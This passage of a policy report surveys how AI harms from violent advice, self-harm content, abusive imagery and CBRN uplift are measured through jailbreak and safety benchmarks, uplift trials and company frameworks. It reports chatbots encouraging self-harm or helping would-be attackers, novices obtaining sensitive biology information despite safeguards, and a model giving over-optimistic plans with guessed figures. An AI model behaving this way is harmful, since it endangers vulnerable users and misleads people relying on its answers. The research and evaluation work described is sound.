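Stricter treatment can also drive users away. OpenAI says that after a series of safe completions in fall 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A user who fears being reported could also leave, perhaps for an open-weight model that no company monitors. This is a reason for reviewers to report a serious threat when they first find it, since they may not get another chance.

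### Claims that do not depend on a warning

Even if a court finds that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the company could still face claims about what ChatGPT wrote, because the plaintiffs also accuse it of helping and encouraging the attack. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for many of them, told Bloomberg, "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). A search engine mostly links to pages other people wrote, but ChatGPT allegedly wrote the praise and the violent stories itself.

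The therapist comparison is of limited use for these claims because Tarasoff's family accused the psychologist of failing to protect her, not of encouraging the killer. If a court finds that ChatGPT's replies contributed to an attack, OpenAI could be held responsible because of them even if no employee had seen the account.

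## How the harms are measured

Lawsuits and police reports concern single conversations, so they don't show how often a system produces harmful content. Testers estimate this with safety benchmarks, in which they give every system the same prompts and count the unacceptable answers.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Testers write prompts for each harm category and send them to the system under test, which may be a bare model or a finished product with its filters. A judge then checks each answer against a set of rules. The judge is usually another language model, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers for every release. The main result is the share of answers that break the rules.

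Developers could train a system on a test's prompts and raise its score without making it safer. AILuminate therefore has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language, according to MLCommons.

The score also depends on choices about the test. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts about violence and 10% of prompts about self-harm. With 500 prompts on each subject, it would give 10 unacceptable answers about violence and 50 about self-harm, or 6% overall. Each later row of the table changes one thing about the test while the chatbot stays the same.

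| Test | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| **500 prompts on each subject, one attempt, perfect judge** | 6.0% |
| **800 prompts on violence and 200 on self-harm** | 3.6% |
| **Judge misses 10% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones** | 10.1% |
| **Five attempts per prompt, counting any bad answer as a failure** | 25.3% |
| **Only answers with usable help count, assumed to be a third of the bad ones** | 2.0% |

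The judge raises the rate because good answers greatly outnumber bad ones, so it flags 47 good answers along with 54 bad ones. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-flag rate from the reported rate and dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here, (10.1% − 5%) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) gives 6% again. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on these answers as on the ones used to check it.

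The figure for five attempts assumes that all prompts on a subject are equally likely to fail each time. If the same 60 prompts always failed and the others never did, the rate would stay at 6%. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. Repeated attempts are a better model of someone determined to get a fake nude than of a casual user, who is more likely to try once.

Counting only usable help makes sense for requests for instructions. It works badly for suicide, where encouragement alone can do harm.

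### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Researchers have long disagreed about what counts as a failure by the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies of jailbreaks count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal. Others require a real attempt to answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful goal. The same jailbreak can therefore have very different success rates in different papers.

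Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 to make such results comparable. It includes 510 harmful behaviors and a classifier that detects whether an answer carries out the behavior. It also fixes the length of the answers, because the researchers found that changing it could change the success rate by up to 30%.

StrongREJECT, released the same year by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, measures how useful a harmful answer is. A refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1, so two ratings of 3 give a score of 0.5. Many jailbreaks with high published success rates scored poorly because the models stopped refusing but gave vague or useless answers.

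### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate's current rules score encouragement and practical help separately, each from 0 to 2. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns an attack but explains how to carry it out is therefore a violation, and so is one that praises the attack without giving instructions. An answer that carries out a harmful request as if it were routine also counts as treating the harm as acceptable.

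Nine reviewers tried these rules on 40 answers. They agreed more on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on encouragement (0.54) or practical help (0.63).

The benchmark grades a system by comparing its violation rate with a reference rate based on the two safest small open-weight models. If the reference rate is 2%, a system with a rate of 1% or less gets "Very Good," one between 1% and 3% gets "Good," one from 3% to just under 6% gets "Fair," and anything higher gets "Poor." "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less, whatever the reference. A "Good" grade therefore means a system is about as safe as its competitors, and the grade could fall if they improved.

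MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems, all based on models from 2024 or earlier. Four scored Very Good, including two versions of Claude 3.5, and eight scored Good, including GPT-4o. Two scored Fair, one scored Poor and none scored Excellent. Both Fair systems came from Mistral and rose to Good when the testers added a filter to check their output.

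MLCommons has since tested many more models, 109 according to its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. But companies can keep their systems out of the published results. MLCommons left systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA out of its French results because the companies had prohibited benchmarking or asked to be left out. If companies that expect bad grades are more likely to do this, the published results make the industry look safer than it is.

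### AILuminate's October 2026 results

The newest results in the AILuminate family come from a benchmark that Maple and colleagues published in October 2026. It mainly tests resistance to jailbreaks, but the researchers also sent the same requests in plain form to eight open-weight models. They used 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards and got 192 answers per hazard. The table shows the hazards closest to the two NIST categories, along with weapons for comparison.

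| Hazard | Unacceptable answers to plain prompts | Approximate count out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| **Violent crimes** | 1.6% | 3 |
| **Indiscriminate weapons** | 3.6% | 7 |
| **Child sexual exploitation** | 5.2% | 10 |
| **Sex-related crimes** | 7.3% | 14 |
| **Suicide and self-harm** | 14.1% | 27 |
| **Hate** | 17.7% | 34 |
| **Sexual content** | 20.3% | 39 |

The models did much worse on self-harm than on violent crime. That fits the pattern in the lawsuits and the tests with simulated teenagers, where a person in distress may not look like someone making a forbidden request. But the numbers are so small that one more bad answer would have raised the failure rate on violent crime by a third.

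The researchers kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve models in an earlier trial, then favored those that most models had handled safely. They chose these prompts because a jailbreak could make a difference on them, so the rates don't describe typical harmful requests. The prompts also came from the public practice set, so developers may have trained some of the models on them.

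The judge's accuracy is also in doubt. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unacceptable answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. These error rates come from replies to jailbreaks, which are hard to grade, and they cannot hold for plain prompts. If they did, the measured failure rate would be at least 37.9% for any system, yet the overall rate on plain prompts was 11.1%. The judge must be more accurate on answers to plain prompts, but the paper does not measure by how much.

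Jailbreaks raised the overall rate to 18.7%. The test left out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly because the terms of such services may prohibit adversarial testing.

### The October 2026 study of image generators

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026), Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos had eight people rate a sample of 1,500 images from five open-weight image generators, with at least four ratings per image. To produce the images, they had a language model rewrite news captions as prompts for violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures, and ran the generators with the external filters switched off.

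The researchers counted even mildly harmful images as unsafe. The last column below leaves the mild ones out.

| Prompts | Content in the images | Any severity | Moderate or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gore** | Violence | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| **Sexual** | Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| **Self-harm** | Violence | 71.9% | 61.9% |
| **Self-harm** | Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% |

The original captions served as a control. At least 96% of the images made from them were safe on every measure, so the rewritten prompts caused nearly all of the harmful content.

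Prompts about self-harm produced violent images about twice as often as they produced images of self-harm. A picture can show a bleeding person without showing that they hurt themselves, and the raters also considered whether an image seemed to promote self-harm. Testing only for self-harm would miss many graphic pictures that could distress someone at risk.

The models also differed greatly. Raters found self-harm in 60% of the images that FLUX.1-dev made from self-harm prompts but in only 4% of those from AbsoluteReality, a model altered by its users and marketed for explicit content. The lower figure may be because AbsoluteReality is worse at drawing what the prompt describes. It is unlikely to have better safeguards. Each percentage comes from about 50 images.

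The study also shows that using the same automated judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge can change the ranking. For sexual prompts, people found sexual content in 66% of the sampled images from FLUX.1-dev and 54% of those from AbsoluteReality. OpenAI's moderation service, run on the full set of images, flagged 10.4% of FLUX.1-dev's and 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's. A benchmark that relied on the service would have made FLUX.1-dev look much safer than AbsoluteReality. Some of the gap between the human and automated figures may come from mild images that people counted as sexual.

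The eight raters agreed closely about sex, violence and self-harm but less about hate speech and stereotypes. All had a Greek cultural background, which matters more for the last two categories. Because the filters were off and the prompts were deliberately shocking, the results show what the models can produce, not what a user of a commercial service would see.

### UniSAFE

Many products now handle text and pictures together, so a harmful request can be spread over several inputs. A user might upload two harmless photographs and ask the model to combine them into something abusive. UniSAFE, a March 2026 benchmark from Lee and colleagues, tests this with 6,802 scenarios. It adapts the same harmful image to four kinds of request, so differences in the results reflect how the user asks rather than what they want. It does the same with harmful text for three other kinds of request.

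| Request | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Image from text** | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| **Edit of one image** | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| **Combination of several images** | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| **Image edited over several turns** | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| **Text from text** | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| **Text from an image** | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| **Text from an image and text** | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 failed most often when it had to combine images, and Gemini failed most often when it edited a single image over several turns. Filters that check each input separately are likely to miss both kinds of request.

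A low failure rate doesn't always mean that a model is safe. Show-o, a small open model, produced no harmful text from images, but its average risk rating on that task was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1. It therefore almost never refused, and apparently failed to understand the requests or to carry them out. Its more capable successor, Show-o2, gave harmful answers 13.2% of the time. Testers should report refusals and harmless answers separately, since a weak model may become dangerous once its developer improves it.

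The average ratings from UniSAFE's three AI judges closely matched those of human reviewers, with a correlation of 0.96. But one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also helped write the scenarios and was one of the models tested. Using three judges reduces the effect of any bias Gemini has toward its own answers but does not remove it.

### System cards and average scores

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which describes the product's safeguards and test results, gives failure rates close to 1% or lower for sexual content, violence and self-harm. These rates are far below those that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found, mainly because OpenAI tested the whole product with its filters on. The prompts and rules also differed, so the gap does not measure how much the filters help.

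The percentages do not measure how severe the failures were or whether a user who tried again would succeed. They also give little information about the fake nude of a classmate, which has no separate result. OpenAI chose the prompts and the rules for its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

Independent tests avoid that conflict of interest, but their average scores can hide differences between models on the harms covered here. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores from Stanford's HELM AIR benchmark, on which 1 is the best possible result. GPT-5 had a higher average than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.93 to 0.90, because of a large lead on system and operational risks. But Claude scored higher, 0.88 to 0.83, on content safety, the group that includes violence, self-harm and sexual content. A school choosing a chatbot for teenagers would learn more from the content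 safety score.

Some older tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the leading models from one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks. It also finds that developers of leading models publish results on responsible AI benchmarks much less often than on capability benchmarks.

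### Testing for CSAM

A tester can check whether a model will make violent pictures by asking for them and looking at the results. Doing the same for child sexual abuse material can be a crime, because if the model complies, the test creates an illegal image. The tester may also break the law by keeping the image as evidence or sending it to a colleague.

Developers can assess indirectly whether a model could produce sexual images of children by testing separately whether it produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, so the developer can treat it as dangerous without trying to generate such images. The separate tests cannot show how often the model would produce them or whether a safeguard would reliably block them.

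Testers can also disconnect the image generator and check whether the earlier safeguards block a request. This avoids producing a picture, but it misses cases in which an innocent prompt produces an illegal image. Another option is to test a harmless combination of concepts in place of the illegal one. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* used pictures of children wearing glasses to study whether removing children from the training data stops a model from generating such pictures. The result is useful evidence about how models combine concepts, but it may not apply to sexual content.

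Testing for non-consensual images of adults is easier because the tester can use an invented person, as AI Forensics did, or a volunteer.

The law on direct testing for CSAM differs by place:

- **European Union:** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that produce CSAM or lack adequate safeguards against it, explains in its preamble that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation. But this applies only where national law recognizes a defense for people who act with a legal right, so a tester still has to check the law of each country.
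- **United Kingdom:** In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test models for CSAM. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.
- **United States:** As of 2025, federal law had no general exemption for safety testing. It offered a narrow defense to people who possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but that defense did not cover making the images.

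The EU regulation also calls for safeguards that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing such material. A company in a country without a clear legal defense may therefore need to show that its safeguards work even though it isn't allowed to test them directly. Authorization solves this problem for a few organizations, but it leaves fewer outsiders able to check their results.

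### Benchmark rates and real use

A benchmark measures how a system responds to prompts that testers chose. To estimate the number of victims from its failure rate, a researcher would need to know how many people make similar requests, how often the product fails on those requests, and how often a failure leads to harm.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time. These figures can't be combined to estimate how many people ChatGPT failed, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test and one person may have many conversations in a week. A reply can also fall short of the standard without hurting anyone,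 and a reply that meets it may not help.

Evidence from real use starts with known harm and usually lacks a total to compare it with, so it usually can't show how common the harm is. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each entry, but they rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor searches news in several languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Both counts cover every kind of AI incident, including many unrelated to violence or sexual abuse.

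The difference between the two totals shows how much the count depends on the method. Counting incidents is also different from counting victims. The Grok episode could appear as one entry although it involved millions of images. A suicide that nobody connected with a chatbot, or a fake nude that the victim never discovered, would not appear.

Image counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because one victim may appear in hundreds of pictures and a wholly synthetic picture may show no real person. Even a complete record of harmful chatbot replies would not show what each user would have done without them. Uplift studies address only part of that question, by testing whether AI makes a harmful task easier.

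## How these harms differ from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than with other available means. It matters greatly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because someone with accurate instructions still has to make the weapon, whereas a fake nude needs no further step once the AI has generated it.

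NIST defines the CBRN category as easier access to, or synthesis of, "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials. The April 2024 draft, as quoted in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), mentioned only information. The final wording also covers a model that combines scattered facts or designs something nobody has published. NIST's definitions of dangerous advice and abusive imagery don't mention capabilities, since a harmful reply or picture is enough to meet them.

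### Expected harm in three cases

NIST describes risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. For deliberate misuse, a rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

**Expected harm = requests with harmful intent × chance the system complies × uplift × damage per success**

Uplift here means how much the system's help adds to the requester's chance of success. The numbers below are invented and cover one year on one service.

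| | CBRN help | Advice on an ordinary assault | Fake nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests with harmful intent** | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Chance the system complies** | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| **Uplift** | 0.1% | 0.5% | 60% |
| **Damage per success** | 100,000 deaths | 1 serious injury | 1 person depicted |
| **Expected harm** | 100 deaths | 20 serious injuries | 30,000 people depicted |

The totals have different units, so ranking them would mean deciding how many fake nudes are as bad as a death. About 80 fake nudes would appear each day, so the company could soon see whether a new filter reduced them. The CBRN total represents one attack in a thousand years that kills 100,000 people. Almost every year would pass without an attack even if the safeguards were useless, so a year without one would tell the company little about whether they worked.

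The CBRN total is also the least certain. The expected harm would be 10 deaths if the uplift were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and 1,000 if the uplift were 1%. No experiment could distinguish between such small probabilities.

Averages can also understate the risk from the most dangerous person. Suppose one of the 20 people is a trained biologist who gets past the safeguards half the time and gains 2% from the help, while the other 19 gain nothing. The average uplift is still 0.1%, and the average chance of compliance could still be 5%. But the expected harm rises from 100 deaths to 1,000, because the person who can use the answer is also the most likely to get it.

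The formula works poorly for self-harm. It starts with a harmful intention, but a chatbot that encourages a lonely user may help create one.

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft guide for developers that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. It advises developers to estimate how often people might attempt each kind of misuse and how much the model would help them compared with other resources, including other AI models.

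### What a safeguard has to reduce

The damage from a CBRN attack depends on vaccines, hospitals and emergency services, so an AI company can do little to limit it. The company can make its model less likely to comply with requests for help, even when someone keeps trying. It also has to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief could remove the refusals and raise the chance of compliance to nearly 100%.

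Refusals do less to prevent an ordinary assault, since most attackers need no advice. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 people in the example would attack someone without any help. Refusing every request for advice would prevent the 20 injuries that the advice adds. Calming the user or warning the police would prevent 40 attacks if it worked in just 2% of those 2,000 cases. The most useful safeguard therefore detects the intention to attack and responds to it.

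For a fake nude, the chance that the service complies matters most because the picture itself is the harm. Removing it later can limit how many people see it. The invented uplift of 60% assumes that 40% of the people the service refuses would get the picture elsewhere. Closing nudification sites would lower that share, so each refusal would prevent more harm.

### Evidence on biological uplift

NIST's July 2024 profile cited research in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning biological attacks. The models tested are now long out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

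A good answer on a test does not necessarily help anyone in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift," the ability to carry out the work. Larger studies have since found a wide gap between the two.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured knowledge by giving 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some participants had AI and others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

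The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which weakens the comparison with them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so more skilled users might have gained more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In summer 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease.

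| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed the three core tasks** | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| **Grew cells successfully** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. Participants with AI also got further on average, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

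A common explanation for such results is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and chats. One task required choosing pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group counted as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded.

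The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence that today's models are safe. Their finding does not show how much today's models would help, because a novice with better advice may still end up with contaminated cells.

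*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, relying on attackers' inexperience for protection could fail even without AI. But every participant in the 2025 trial had a fully equipped laboratory, legal supplies and no need for secrecy. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies in secret, and then spread the agent. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of actual risk.

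Almost all of this evidence concerns biology. Little of it applies to nuclear weapons, for which the main obstacle is getting material that governments guard closely.

### What Anthropic's own tests found

Companies can test models before release and without the safeguards customers encounter. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

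In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it found the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It concluded that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Two years earlier, NIST had described only minimal help.

In tests reported in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, one person's experience can change the result considerably.

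The model often presented optimistic plans and revised them only when a user objected. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. An expert is more likely to catch such errors, which may be one reason AI helps experts more than novices in practice. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

Anthropic also judged its November model, Mythos 5.2, to be below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model for difficult but beneficial research. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have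 changed it. Without a number set in advance, a company can keep deciding that each small improvement is not enough to reach the threshold.

Real attempts at biological misuse are hard to count. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, which Anthropic published in September, of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research, but these are not a count of all attempts. OpenAI, by contrast, files a huge number of child-exploitation reports. This difference suggests why a company can learn about abusive images from experience but has to study biological misuse mainly through tests.

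### Thresholds, narrow filters and secure weights

Anthropic and OpenAI both have frontier safety frameworks, policies that require stronger protections once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in version 3.4 since July, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures protect against both misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises to keep at least these protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For Mythos 5.1, it lists real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks, and security for the model weights.

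The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a similar pair of thresholds for biological and chemical capability. A model's capability is "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

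OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If each model were instead compared with its competitors, five companies could release equally dangerous models and each argue that its own added almost nothing to the other four. A fixed baseline measures what AI has added overall, but it is less useful for deciding whether withholding one particular model would prevent an attack.

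The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery and violent content only as examples of other risks that a company might identify as systemic. A company therefore always has to assess CBRN risk but has more discretion over whether to assess the risks from these kinds of content.

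| | CBRN weapons | Violent or self-harm advice | Abusive imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When strong safeguards are needed** | When a model may be able to give serious help | From a chatbot's first release | From an image generator's first release |
| **Main filter** | Narrow classifiers for a few technical subjects | Broad policies and attention to the whole conversation | Checks on the request, the photograph and the result |
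| **Legitimate specialists** | Vetted access | Usually impossible to identify | Consent, which is hard to verify |
| **Value of securing the weights** | High while few models are as capable | Low, since encouragement requires little ability | Low where capable open-weight models already exist |
| **After a failure** | Public health and emergency response | Crisis care or police | Removal of the image and legal remedies |

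A narrow subject makes a classifier easier to build. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. Waibl and colleagues left these classifiers out of BELLS-O because Anthropic uses them with its own models and doesn't offer them as a separate product.

Even narrow filters block a lot of harmless work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its safeguards blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, but kept blocking work with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the aim was to reduce false positives. The change helped students of ordinary cell biology but may not have helped vaccine researchers.

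Anthropic offers such researchers vetted access. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Biomedical organizations can apply to use Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This works because virologists are few and have employers who can confirm their work. A company can't ask every crime writer for credentials, and a teenager who needs to talk about suicide should not have to apply.

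### Explosives, poisons and terrorist planning

The boundary between CBRN risk and other dangerous advice is least clear for weapons that are technically difficult but cause limited damage. The table shows where four requests would fall under the published definitions.

| Request for help with | NIST | AILuminate | BELLS-O | Anthropic's CB-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pathogen for mass release** | CBRN | Indiscriminate Weapons | CBRN | Yes |
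| **A large conventional bomb** | Illegal activities, or CBRN as a "dangerous material" | Indiscriminate Weapons | Physical Harm | No |
| **Poisoning one person** | Illegal activities, or CBRN | Violent Crimes | Physical Harm or CBRN | No |
| **A mass shooting** | Illegal activities | Violent Crimes | Physical Harm | No |

Lists differ in whether they group weapons by substance or by scale of harm. AILuminate puts high-yield explosives with CBRN weapons because both can kill many people at once. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy also groups them, but the company's CB-1 threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons. A request about high-yield explosives can therefore violate the strictest part of the usage policy without counting toward the threshold that triggers the company's strongest protections.

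The substance alone is a poor guide to whether a poisoning request belongs in the CBRN category. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under a law that implements the international ban on chemical weapons. She had put irritating chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The US Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such an ordinary local crime. An AI company that put every poisoning request in its CBRN category would make the same mistake as the prosecutors, and its most specialized reviewers would spend much of their time on domestic disputes.

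Explosives also matter to the debate over uplift. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Making an explosive also requires different skills from growing a virus.

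The same attack shows that technical difficulty can be a poor measure of danger. In July 2011 the bomb killed eight people in Oslo. Another 69 people died in the attacker's assault on the island of Utøya, 67 of them from gunshots, and using the guns required no knowledge of chemistry. A safeguard focused on the bomb would have addressed only the eight deaths in Oslo.

Terrorist planning can involve conventional or CBRN weapons. Choosing a target, avoiding the police and writing a manifesto are much the same whether the weapon is a rifle or a pathogen. Mythos 5.1's reviewers found it very strong at planning and logistics, which a narrow biology classifier has difficulty detecting because the words may be about travel or shipping. The general safeguards against violent advice are therefore also part of the protection against CBRN attacks. In CCDH's test, most chatbots helped users who had shown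 an interest in shootings and bombings, which is a reason to doubt those safeguards.

### The dispute over priorities

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons but not for suicide, ordinary violence or sexual imagery, so a chatbot could do badly on all three without crossing a CBRN threshold. Other policies cover those harms, but usually without a published level of danger at which the company must stop a release.

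Critics say this reflects misplaced priorities. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from harm AI already causes, including deepfake pornography. Their criticism was broader than CBRN weapons, but it applies to these frameworks too. Fake nudes have many known victims, most of them women and girls, whereas nobody has shown that AI has caused a mass-casualty biological attack. Companies have paid experts for detailed studies of biological uplift, yet OpenAI's image system card gives no separate result for sexual fakes of real people.

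A company can observe common harms, change its product and check whether they decline. Defenders of separate rules can argue that it can't safely learn about pandemics this way, since the first failure could kill more people than decades of ordinary misuse. The company therefore needs to decide what to do before release, using evidence that is bound to be incomplete. CBRN testing also requires scarce experts, secrecy about the results and, in some cases, security clearances. Requiring all of this for every harm would slow testing without helping, for example, a suicidal user.

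The case for special treatment depends on the uplift being real. In 2024 the evidence was thin, and critics could reasonably argue that companies were guarding against a speculative danger. The 2026 studies and Anthropic's assessments weaken that objection, but the size of the risk remains very uncertain.

The defense is less convincing as a reason to have no firm release rules for common harms. Learning from experience means somebody is harmed first, and a death by suicide is as irreversible as a death from a pathogen. xAI, for example, restricted Grok's image editing only after people had been hurt.

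Part of the dispute is whether work on these harms competes with work on CBRN risks. A virologist can't easily switch to suicide prevention, so cutting biological testing would not automatically improve a model's replies to people in crisis. But both kinds of work need engineers, computing power and a company's willingness to delay a product, all of which are limited. Separate teams and methods make sense, but the CBRN team doesn't have to be the only one that can stop a release.

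A rule for common harms could also be much simpler. For example, it could require a company to show, before releasing an image editor, that the editor refuses plain requests to undress an invented person. A tester can check that in a day, while the laboratory trial of biological uplift took eight weeks.

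## What official guidance and law require

No US federal law requires a company to show, before releasing an image editor, that the editor refuses to undress people in images. In the EU, a company whose editor doesn't refuse has probably been breaking the law since December 2, 2026. Both the US and the EU have fewer specific rules on dangerous advice.

### NIST's suggested actions

NIST numbers each action in its generative AI profile and tags it with the risks it addresses. The first letters stand for the framework's four functions: govern (GV), map (MP), measure (MS) and manage (MG). Five of the actions most relevant here are:

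| Action | Suggestion | Tagged for dangerous advice | Tagged for abusive imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GV-1.4-001** | Have policies and mechanisms against "generating CSAM, NCII or content that violates the law" | Yes | Yes |
| **MG-3.2-005** | "Implement content filters," including for CSAM and NCII | Yes | Yes |
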